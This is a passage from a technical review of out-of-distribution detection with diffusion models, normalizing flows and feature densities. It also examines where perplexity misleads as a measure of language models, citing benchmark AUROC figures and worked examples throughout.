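An autoencoder can reveal outliers by reconstructing them badly, but this depends on the size of its bottleneck. If the bottleneck is too narrow, the network reconstructs even normal images badly, and if it is too wide, the network can copy anything, including outliers.

*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed bottleneck with noise. Adding more noise to an image leaves less of it intact, so a diffusion model has to fill in more from what it learned in training. One trained model therefore provides bottlenecks of every width. The method reconstructs each image from 100 noise levels and compares each reconstruction with the original by squared pixel error and by a perceptual distance based on the features of a recognition network. It then standardises these 200 numbers using normal images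 and averages them.

This gave an AUROC of 0.979 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.032, and a diffusion model with a single noise level and only pixel error scored 0.378. Because that diffusion model differs from the full method in both the number of noise levels and the measure of error, we can't tell which matters more. The full method scored only 0.685 against CelebA. It barely distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from their mirror images (0.505), though mirrored photographs are hardly outliers.

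### Why foreign images can be easier to restore

Reconstruction error can be inverted just as likelihood can. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain this by splitting the difference in squared error into two parts. Let D_p be the ideal denoiser for the training distribution p, and D_q the ideal denoiser for the outliers q. At any noise level,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\lVert x-D_p\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\lVert x-D_p\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\lVert x-D_q\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\lVert x-D_p\rVert^2}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\lVert D_q-D_p\rVert^2}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

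The mismatch is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser, and it is never negative. The difference in difficulty is negative when outliers are easier to denoise than normal images, with the ideal denoiser used for each. If this negative difference is larger in size than the mismatch, the outliers have the lower error. The entropy explanation of likelihood inversion has the same form, with entropy in place of difficulty and KL divergence in place of mismatch.

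Reconstruction error fails on the same Gaussian example as likelihood. Suppose the training data follow a standard Gaussian, the outliers have half the variance, and the added noise has variance 1. The ideal denoiser for the training data halves each noisy value. Its squared error averages 0.5 per dimension on the training data and 0.375 on the outliers. A denoiser made for the outliers would reach 0.333. The outliers are therefore easier to denoise by 0.167, and the mismatch between the denoiser and the outliers adds back only 0.042.

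To check this on real images, Javid and colleagues used a separate denoiser for SVHN to estimate both parts. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of SVHN's advantage from being easier to denoise. Denoising error alone had an AUROC for detecting SVHN of 0.148 with the CIFAR-10 model and 0.122 with the CIFAR-100 model.

These figures don't contradict the good result Graham and colleagues reported. Javid and colleagues measured pixel error at fairly low noise levels, where local detail matters most. When they ran Graham and colleagues' method in their own comparison, it scored 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The decomposition applies to squared error, not to a perceptual distance.

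### How uncertain the denoiser is

A denoiser predicts the average of all the clean images that could have produced a noisy one. How much those images differ, measured by the posterior covariance, can reveal outliers that the denoising error does not.

Suppose normal inputs are always −1 or 1, equally often, and an outlier is 0. Under very heavy noise, the denoiser predicts something close to 0 for every input, so it restores the outlier almost perfectly and misses the normal inputs by about 1. The posterior variance, however, can be higher for the outlier. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a noisy value of 0 is equally likely to have come from −1 or 1, which gives a variance of 1. A noisy value of 1 almost certainly came from 1, and the variance is about 0.001. Noisy outliers fall near 0 more often than noisy normal inputs do, so their average variance is higher. Javid and colleagues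 prove a version of this result for data on two parallel sheets with outliers midway between them.

The covariance can be read off from the denoiser itself. If y is the clean input plus noise of variance σ², then

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid y] = \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial D_p(y)}{\partial y}$$

so a denoiser is most uncertain where a small change in its input changes its output most. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, nudge a noisy image in several directions, see how the output changes, and repeat the process to find the directions of greatest change. Their score adds up the largest eigenvalues of the covariance, usually three, over several noise levels.

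*EigenScore* argues that denoising error, and hence the covariance, must be larger on average for outliers, because KL divergence can be written as the extra error from using the wrong denoiser. But that identity compares two denoisers on the same images, while a detector compares one denoiser's errors on different images. The decomposition in *DUO* shows that the error can be smaller for outliers. In practice, the eigenvalues of the covariance still detected outliers better than the error did. With fixed settings, they averaged an AUROC of 0.834 over 12 pairs of datasets, compared with 0.652 for squared error.

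The main result in *EigenScore* is higher, at 0.869, but Shoushtari and colleagues tuned the noise levels for each pair of datasets, using validation images that included outliers. For CIFAR-100 against CelebA, this tuning raised the AUROC from 0.448 to 0.700. A user who doesn't know what the outliers will look like can't tune the noise levels this way.

### Sensitivity inside the network

Javid and colleagues measure sensitivity at an intermediate layer instead of at the output, because later layers can weaken or cancel a useful response. They add noise to the image, nudge it both ways along 32 random directions, and record how the layer's features change. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of these changes. In tests with SVHN images as outliers, sensitivity at the best intermediate layers was higher for the outliers than for normal images,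 but at the output it was about the same or lower.

The final score combines sensitivity, z_J, with denoising error, z_R, after standardising both on normal images:

$$S = \gamma z_R + (1-\gamma) z_J$$

For CIFAR-10, the weight γ on denoising error is only 0.21. Javid and colleagues choose the layer and the weight using rotated and upside-down copies of normal images in place of real outliers. This still assumes something about what outliers are like. When they used real outliers to choose the layer and noise levels, the average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920.

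The 0.897 is about six points above EigenScore's 0.838 in the same comparison. Sensitivity alone averaged 0.856 and denoising error alone 0.704, so most of the improvement over denoising error comes from sensitivity. The method also takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore.

### The path from image to noise

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) introduces DiffPath, which detects outliers from the path an image takes as it becomes noise. The method follows a diffusion model's deterministic equation along this path and records the model's noise prediction at every step. The size of the prediction measures how fast the image is changing, and the change in the prediction between steps measures how sharply the path curves. DiffPath fits a distribution to these statistics for normal images and flags an image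 whose values are rare under it.

The model does not have to be trained on the normal images. With a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the rate of change separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.856, and the curvature did so with 0.965. The likelihood from a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave an AUROC of 0.091. Heng and colleagues were surprised that one model could turn unfamiliar images into approximately Gaussian noise, while Bomatter and colleagues rely on unfamiliar images not becoming proper noise. Both can be true, because noise that looks roughly Gaussian can still fail a sensitive test.

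The DiffPath detector's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its designers shrank the larger photographs instead of enlarging the smaller ones. The near-perfect score therefore probably came from detecting the blur that enlarging causes.

Path geometry may also be less useful for newer models. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) argues that ordinary flow-matching models straighten the paths of unfamiliar inputs until the paths look like valid ones. The noise test by Bomatter and colleagues avoids this problem because it examines only the end of the path.

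### Comparisons under one protocol

Scores from different papers are a poor basis for ranking these methods. WAIC, for example, penalises disagreement between models. Three groups computed it with five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. Choi and colleagues reported an AUROC of 1.000, Shoushtari and colleagues 0.760, and Graham and colleagues 0.060.

The table therefore uses only results from Javid and colleagues, who resized all images to 32 by 32 pixels. The average covers all 12 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA.

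| Method | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CelebA | SVHN / CelebA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of states | 0.752 | 0.456 | 0.504 | 0.520 | 0.956 | 0.693 |
| Denoising error alone | 0.148 | 0.827 | 0.601 | 0.697 | 1.000 | 0.704 |
| DiffPath | 0.729 | 0.885 | 0.554 | 0.887 | 0.328 | 0.784 |
| Reconstruction from many noise levels | 0.944 | 0.642 | 0.618 | 0.496 | 0.996 | 0.817 |
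| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.427 | 0.994 | 0.838 |
| Sensitivity alone | 0.988 | 0.800 | 0.861 | 0.501 | 0.900 | 0.856 |
| Sensitivity and denoising error | 0.986 | 0.872 | 0.876 | 0.544 | 0.996 | 0.897 |

The combined score has the best average, but it is barely better than guessing for CIFAR-100 against CelebA. DiffPath does best on that pair, probably in part because the single model it used here had been trained on CelebA, the source of the outliers. That training didn't help for SVHN against CelebA, where DiffPath's ranking was inverted.

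The noise test is missing from this comparison. Its 0.946 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN came from a different model and different test images, so it can't be ranked against the 0.986 in the table.

### What the dataset pairs leave untested

A detector can tell two datasets apart by how their images were taken and processed rather than what they show, because the images come from different cameras and researchers crop, compress and resize them differently. DiffPath's results on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, look suspicious for this reason. It separated TinyImageNet from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.993, but TinyImageNet's photographs are 64 by 64 pixels and had to be shrunk for the test. On CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's and cover a similar range of subjects, it scored only 0.554.

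A stricter test withholds some of a dataset's classes from training and uses them as outliers, so that inliers and outliers come from the same source. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, ran this test on six sets of medical images with a detector based on diffusion paths. With separately trained models, the average AUROC was 0.983 when the outliers came from other datasets but 0.778 when they were withheld classes. The withheld classes are closer to what a hospital needs to detect, such as a disease missing from the training data.

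The choice of training data also mattered more than benchmarks of everyday photographs suggest. On images of blood cells, a model trained on ImageNet scored 0.597 against withheld classes, while one trained on a different set of medical images scored 0.896. Abdi and colleagues conclude that a single model can serve several medical datasets if it is trained on enough images of a similar enough kind.

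Tests on pairs of datasets also don't include attackers trying to avoid detection. Small deliberate changes to an input can move a Glow model's likelihood by thousands of bits, and an attacker could use the same kind of change to manipulate a noise vector or a layer's sensitivity. Neither Bomatter and colleagues nor Javid and colleagues report a test against such an attacker.

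## Where does likelihood work as a detector?

Nearly all the failures described so far involve models of image pixels. Thresholding the likelihood works much better on tables of measurements, such as medical test results or records of bank transactions. It can also work on images if we fit the density model to a recognition network's features instead of to the pixels.

### Forty-seven tables

In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested likelihood on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public collection of outlier detection problems. For each dataset, they trained a small normalizing flow called NICE on half of the normal rows, then tested it on the other half and all the outliers. NICE has a constant volume term, so a row's likelihood depends only on how far its noise vector lies from the centre of the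 Gaussian. They also ran 13 other detectors on the same data, six older methods and seven based on deep networks. The table shows the flow and the next four detectors by mean rank.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean rank of 14 | Ranked ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow with a likelihood threshold | 0.858 | 3.74 | 6% of datasets |
| DRL (deep network) | 0.836 | 5.04 | 9% |
| ICL (deep network) | 0.821 | 5.70 | 26% |
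| Local outlier factor | 0.817 | 6.11 | 26% |
| NeuTraLAD (deep network) | 0.808 | 6.17 | 30% |

The flow tended to give outliers higher likelihoods than normal data on only one dataset, yeast (AUROC 0.465), though its AUROC was between 0.5 and 0.6 on four others. The typicality test, designed to catch outliers whose likelihood is too high, lowered the mean AUROC to 0.818. That makes sense if most outliers in these tables have low likelihood, because flagging high likelihoods then mainly adds false alarms. Real NVP, a more flexible flow than NICE, also did slightly worse than NICE, with a mean AUROC of 0.848.

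Kim and colleagues chose each detector's settings to give the highest mean AUROC over the same 47 datasets. This requires knowing which rows are outliers. Every detector with adjustable settings had this advantage, so it probably inflates the scores more than it changes the ranking. But they tried 27 combinations of settings for the flow and only two for one of the older methods. When they picked the best settings for each dataset separately, the flow's lead over DRL shrank from 0.021 to 0.010.

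The comparison also leaves out a strong competitor, the nearest-neighbour detector, which flags inputs that lie far from their closest training examples. *On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023), which also uses ADBench, notes that such traditional methods reportedly beat deep networks by a significant margin on various benchmarks. The flow might not have come first if this detector had been included, but that would hardly have been evidence against density as a criterion, because the nearest-neighbour detector also ranks inputs by density, though crudely. If the k nearest training examples lie within a distance r of an input with d values, the density there is roughly proportional to 1/r^d.

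### What counts as a failure

Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier found that the likelihoods of normal rows and outliers overlapped a good deal on two tabular datasets, although the outliers had lower likelihood on average. Overlap alone doesn't tell us whether likelihood is misleading or the outliers are simply hard to detect. Kim and colleagues therefore define a "counterintuitive" failure by comparison with other detectors. Let A₀ be the AUROC of likelihood and A₁ to A_k the AUROCs of k other detectors. Likelihood fails if both of these hold:

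$$\frac{1}{k}\,\#\{i : A_i > A_0\} > \beta, \qquad \min_{i:\,A_i > A_0}(A_i - A_0) > \gamma$$

In words, more than a fraction β of the other detectors must beat likelihood, and each of those must beat it by more than γ. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN meets both conditions, since its likelihood has an AUROC of 0.064 in the cited study and other detectors exceed 0.9. The yeast dataset doesn't meet them, because only seven of the 13 detectors beat the flow, one of them by just 0.0002. Eight of the 13 themselves scored below 0.5.

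No table met the definition of failure for any β from 8/13 to 12/13 and any γ from 0.3 to 0.6. None could have at those values of γ, because no detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any table. The result also held for γ as low as 0.002, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the second condition uses the smallest gap, so one detector that barely beats likelihood is enough to rule out a failure. If likelihood scored 0.500, twelve detectors scored 0.95 and the thirteenth scored 0.501, the smallest gap would be 0.001. The figure of 0.166 is better evidence, since it means that no detector in the pool beat likelihood by a very large margin.

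Whether likelihood counts as failing also depends on which detectors are in the pool. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the older methods and with only the deep networks, and again found no failures. But a pool whose members share likelihood's weakness would hide it. The ordinary autoencoder that Graham and colleagues tested did as badly as Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so Glow would not count as failing there in a pool of such autoencoders. And however badly the other detectors do on the yeast data, the flow still ranks a random outlier as more normal than a random normal row 53% of the time.

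### Fewer dimensions

Most tables in ADBench have fewer than 100 columns, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Kim and colleagues extend the entropy argument of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem to show why this could matter. In the simplest case, the model is exact and the d columns are independent, with density p in every column for normal rows and q for outliers. The average log-likelihood of normal rows then exceeds that of outliers by

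$$d\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + H(q) - H(p)\big]$$

If the bracket is negative, outliers have the higher average log-likelihood, and the gap grows in proportion to d. The spread of the log-likelihoods usually grows only with the square root of d, so the log-likelihoods of inliers and outliers overlap less as d grows, and the highest possible AUROC falls at least as fast as 1/d. A weaker version of this result covers columns that form independent groups, with any amount of correlation inside a group. It proves only that a lower bound on the difference falls as d grows, so the difference itself may not fall.

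The theorem explains why an inversion gets worse with more columns, but not why it occurs. In the earlier example of a standard Gaussian and outliers with half its variance, likelihood has an AUROC of 0.33 with two columns, 0.14 with ten and less than 0.001 with a hundred. If the outliers instead have twice the variance, the AUROCs are 0.67, 0.86 and more than 0.999, so extra columns improve detection. Fewer columns make an inversion milder, but it can occur with only two.

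An experiment on images fits this reading. Kim and colleagues reduced each image to between 30 and 1,024 numbers with independent component analysis, which rewrites data as roughly independent quantities. They then trained Real NVP on these numbers. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 numbers to 0.349 with 30. With the datasets swapped, it fell from 0.993 to 0.862. But even with 30 numbers, which is no more than many tables have, models of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA still had AUROCs below 0.5 against SVHN. Conversely, the flow reached 0.875 on InternetAds, which has 1,555 columns, the most of any table in ADBench.

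The kind of outlier probably matters too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets also differ in subject, difficulty and type of anomaly. If outliers in tables tend to be extreme or scattered values, rather than a compact group like the house numbers, low density is close to the right criterion for detecting them.

Dimension may also affect how well a flow learns. In a synthetic test, normal data and outliers came from Gaussians with the same entropy but different means, so an exact model would give the outliers a lower average likelihood. But the AUROC of a trained NICE model fell towards 0.5 as the number of dimensions approached 10,000. The problem mostly disappeared when the two Gaussians swapped roles, and it did not occur when the network used a different activation function, so Kim and colleagues don't attribute it to dimension alone.

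### Weaker correlation between columns

Their second explanation builds on the finding that flows learn to predict pixels from their neighbours, which works on almost any picture. A patient's age and blood pressure have no such simple relationship, so a flow trained on a table has less chance to learn a rule that also fits the outliers.

Kim and colleagues measure how strongly the values in each data point depend on one another. They estimate the dataset's intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbouring points and divide it by the number of values per point. Strong correlation confines the data to fewer directions, which makes this ratio small. CIFAR-10 has an estimated intrinsic dimension of 11 out of 3,072, a ratio of 0.004, and SVHN has 7, a ratio of 0.002. Their ratios for tabular datasets include 0.39 for landsat, 0.70 for magicgamma and 0.81 for waveform.

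The difference between images and tables is clear, but its link to detection is less clear. The ratio was below 0.5 for 82% of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower. That would support the explanation only if the share were smaller among the 19 tables on which the flow ranked first or second.

Like images, some tables have many strongly correlated variables. Gene-expression data can have tens of thousands of them, and Kim and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to it. Biologists usually condense such data before analysing it, for example by combining 25,000 genes into a smaller number of gene sets.

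### Densities over learned features

Image researchers similarly fit a density to a network's learned features. Kirichenko and colleagues had already improved detection this way with a flow. Järve and colleagues used a stronger density model and compared it with leading detectors on OpenOOD, a standard set of tests. They trained a diffusion model on the 512 numbers that a ResNet-18 network, trained to classify the normal images, produces just before its classification layer. They scored each new image by the likelihood of its features, which they computed with the probability-flow equation. They also tried scoring with only the first term of that calculation, the density of the final noise vector.

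The table gives AUROCs. "Near" outliers resemble the training images, as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, and "far" ones differ more. The last column shows the best of six competing detectors that use the same network.

| Trained on | Outliers | Likelihood | Noise density alone | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.935 |
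| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.939 |

On CIFAR-10 the inversion disappears, and likelihood detects SVHN with an AUROC of 0.933 and comes close to the best competitors overall. On ImageNet-200, a set of photographs from 200 classes, likelihood does little better than guessing against near outliers. A nearest-neighbour detector using the same features scored 0.816 against near outliers and 0.932 against far ones, so the features can't be the cause. Even a single Gaussian that ignored all correlations beat the diffusion model, scoring 0.709 and 0.772 respectively. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes or poorly trained.

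*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* reports better results on a larger problem, with all 1,000 classes of ImageNet as normal data and four other image collections as outliers. A diffusion model's likelihood, computed on features from a vision transformer (ViT), had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.929 for the best competitor that did not use class labels. When the diffusion model also received the class predicted for each image, its score rose to 0.964, slightly above the 0.962 of the best competitor that used labels. Working on features also takes little compute. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, which could then score the features of 1,500 images per second.

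### Likelihood or the features?

The ViT gave the best results of all the networks tested. The next table compares likelihood with two other label-free detectors on features from several networks. The residual method measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions in which normal data vary.

| Source of features | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
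| ViT | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| Swin | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.929 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.870 |
| BiT | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.841 |
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |

The AUROC of likelihood varies by as much as 0.31 between networks, while the three detectors never differ by more than 0.065 on the same features. The good results are therefore mostly due to the features. Likelihood was the best of the three detectors on ViT features, but the worst on features from all five other networks trained with labels.

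With poor features, likelihood can again be higher for outliers than for normal data. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images. With its features, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.414 against iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, and the other two detectors also scored below 0.5. On microscope images of tissue, with tumours as the outliers, likelihood scored 0.894 using features from a network trained on such images and 0.613 using features from DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

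The ten sets of image and text features in ADBench show the same dependence. The flow tested by Kim and colleagues beat six deep detectors on nine of them. Its AUROC was 0.953 on CIFAR-10 features, but only 0.619 on Amazon reviews, 0.584 on SVHN and 0.501 on film reviews. No other detector in the comparison exceeded 0.58 on SVHN or 0.54 on film reviews, so those features probably contain little that separates outliers from normal data. Correlation doesn't explain the difference between the two image sets, because their estimated intrinsic dimensions are similarly low for 512 features, at 23 for CIFAR-10 and 18 for SVHN. Both ratios are far below those of typical tables.

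Still, the density model makes some difference. Among many diffusion models trained with different settings on DINOv2 features, those that fitted normal data better also detected outliers better. With models trained on pixels, a better fit had sometimes meant worse detection. The failure on ImageNet-200 also shows that good features are not enough if the density model fits them badly.

Success at detecting outliers from a network's features doesn't show that a generative model of images can recognise images unlike its training data. The ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than the 1,000 classes that counted as normal, so it may already have learned from objects like those in the outlier sets. A network's features also discard much of the image, and two images with the same features get the same likelihood. Even an exact density over features therefore can't detect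 an outlier that differs from normal images only in what the network discards.

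## Does likelihood mislead for language models too?

Researchers also train language models by maximum likelihood, and they use the likelihood to rank models, flag unfamiliar inputs and catch attacks, as they do with image models. Several of the failures seen with images also occur with text, but some do not.

### Perplexity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, define the perplexity of a text of n tokens as

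$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big) = P(x)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01 to the power −1/4, or about 3.2. This is equivalent to guessing among 3.2 equally probable tokens at every step, so lower is better. Perplexity equals 2 to the power of the bits per token, so PixelCNN's 3.14 bits per colour value would be a perplexity of about 8.8, compared with 256 for uniform guessing among 256 values.

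Text is discrete, so P(x) is a true probability without any added noise. But perplexity still depends on how the model splits text into tokens, which is arbitrary. Suppose two models both give a text of 1,000 characters a probability of 2 to the power −800. If one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 9.2 and 16, although both would compress the text equally well. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens avoids this. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) compared 90 models by their average negative log-likelihood per byte.

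### What perplexity predicts

When models differ in size or amount of training, those with lower perplexity are usually more capable. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation between −0.9 and −1 on each coding benchmark. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. The training loss predicted their scores on 12 tasks, regardless of model size. On four benchmarks of exam questions and mathematics, all three models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of about 9, then gradually improved.

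More scale and more training tend to improve both perplexity and task performance, which makes it easy to predict one from the other. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, instead trained 50 versions of a model at a fixed size of 1 billion parameters, varying the data and the training objective, and then fine-tuned each version on several tasks. They compared all 1,225 pairs of versions. Guessing would pick the better version of a pair half the time, but the version with the lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in only 33% of pairs on commonsense reasoning, 38% on questions answered with retrieved documents, and 35% on questions answered from memory.

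One likely reason is that some versions had learned to fill gaps in a text rather than predict the next token. This could worsen their ordinary perplexity without making them less useful after fine-tuning. Perplexity measured on filled gaps identified the better version in 61% to 70% of pairs. A short test on retrieval questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, identified it in 70% to 77%.

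### Long documents

A model can have a low perplexity on a long document and still make poor use of the earlier parts. Fang and colleagues measured the perplexity of several models on government reports and compared it with their scores on three long-document benchmarks. The correlations were −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33, whereas they would be near −1 if low perplexity were a good predictor of high scores.

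Their explanation is that most tokens can be predicted from the text just before them. To find the others, they use a strong model to compute each token's log-probability twice, once with all the preceding text, l, and once with only the last 4,096 tokens, s:

$$\mathrm{LSD}(x_i) = \log P(x_i\mid l_i) - \log P(x_i\mid s_i)$$

They keep a token if this difference is above 2, which means the distant text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable. They also require a log-probability above −2 with the full text, which removes tokens that are hard to predict even with all the context. Perplexity on only the remaining tokens had correlations of −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84 with the three benchmarks.

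*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied the same criteria to 10,000 government reports, and 1.42% of the tokens met them. If a model's loss rose by 2 nats on each of those tokens and did not change elsewhere, its overall perplexity would rise by only 3%.

*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) also found that neither pretraining loss nor the loss from later training on long texts correlated well with long-document ability. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) extended the input length of a Llama 2 model and tested it on long arithmetic problems. At 8,192 tokens, the extension cut perplexity from over 100 to 4.39, but the lower perplexity overstated how well the model could do the arithmetic. Perplexity works better when the models compared are very similar. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites a study in which perplexity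 did track long-document scores among versions of one Llama 2 model that differed only in how researchers had extended the input length.

### Right and wrong answers

Averaging can also hide a wrong answer. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this for copying a string of zeros and ones in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Suppose a model copies 1,000 zeros with near certainty, and we change one zero to a one. In a long enough string, a single changed symbol hardly affects the output of a Transformer, the standard design for language models, so the model still writes 1,000 zeros, which is now the wrong answer. If the model gave the correct symbol a probability of one in a million, its loss at that position is 13.8 nats, but this adds only 0.014 to the average. The perplexity is 1.014, where 1 is perfect, and it gets closer to 1 as the string grows. Veličković and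 colleagues observed the same trend in a small Transformer and, less clearly, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

Perplexity can also favour the less accurate model when each answer is a single token. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its chosen answer a probability c, and is right a share a of the time. Then

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

A model that is right 70% of the time with confidence c = 0.6 has a perplexity of 1.88. A model that is right 80% of the time with c = 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.53, which is worse than the perplexity of 2 for a coin flip. Ranking the second model lower is reasonable for someone who will act on the probabilities, since it is badly overconfident, but anyone who only reads the answers should prefer the second model.

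To see how often this happens in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of the lengths used in training (up to 16 symbols), perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across the copies. On strings of 128 symbols, longer than any used in training, the correlation was positive, meaning that copies with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

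Likelihood can still help to choose between answers. In *ReThinker* (2026), a system for scientific reasoning, correct answers mostly had lower perplexity than incorrect ones. The system began with 141 correct selections and then reconsidered its choices. It gained 7 correct selections in the first round when it used perplexity as a guide, but the number fell when it didn't.

### The most probable text

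Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that searching for the most probable continuation produces poor text, so likelihood does not measure the quality of text. They had GPT-2 Large, a language model from that year, continue the openings of web pages using several methods, with 5,000 passages for each. The methods included greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step; beam search, which keeps track of several highly probable continuations at once; and pure sampling, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

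| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

In one example, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Such loops continue because each repetition makes the phrase more probable.

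The low perplexity of these loops doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Even under an exact model, the single most probable sequence can be very unlike a typical one. If a coin is slightly biased toward heads, for example, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence includes many tails. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that ordinary writing keeps returning to less predictable words because people avoid stating the obvious.

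Pure sampling gives clearer evidence of an error. Samples from an exact model would have about the same perplexity as human writing, but GPT-2's samples had almost twice the perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tens of thousands of improbable tokens at each step, which together receive too much probability. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) that dropping tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability.

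Cutting off improbable tokens improves the writing, but it makes the system's perplexity infinite if a human-written test text contains even one token that the system can no longer produce. Likelihood is therefore an unreliable measure of sample quality in text, much as it is in images.

### MAUVE

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, proposed a score that compares generated texts directly with human ones. Let P be the distribution of human text and Q that of generated text. KL(Q||P) penalises implausible text and KL(P||Q) penalises missing variety, but either can be infinite, so MAUVE compares P and Q with a mixture of the two, R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Each λ between 0 and 1 gives one point on a curve,

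$$\Big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

where c is a scaling constant, usually 5. The score is the area under the curve, and it is 1 only if P and Q are the same.

Nobody can compute these divergences over all possible texts, so Pillutla and colleagues use GPT-2 to turn each text into a feature vector. They then group the vectors into 500 clusters and compare the shares of human and generated texts in each cluster.

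For web text, greedy decoding had a MAUVE score of 0.02, pure sampling 0.88 and nucleus sampling 0.94. Human raters also preferred nucleus to pure sampling. A common alternative to MAUVE is to measure the gap in perplexity between generated and human text. To show the weakness of this alternative, Pillutla and colleagues began each text with random tokens and chose the rest so that the overall perplexity matched that of human writing. The gap was only 0.05, compared with 1.54 for nucleus sampling, so by that measure the nonsense was better than the nucleus samples, although its MAUVE score was 0.06.

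Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE's ranking correlated at 0.952 with human judgements of how human-like the text was, compared with 0.810 for the perplexity gap. Eight combinations is a small sample. Like the Fréchet Inception Distance, MAUVE also depends on another network's features and would give a high score to a system that copied stored examples. For models that generate speech, *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) also found measures that agree with human ratings better than perplexity does. By those measures, the best model came much closer to human speech.

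### Detecting unfamiliar text

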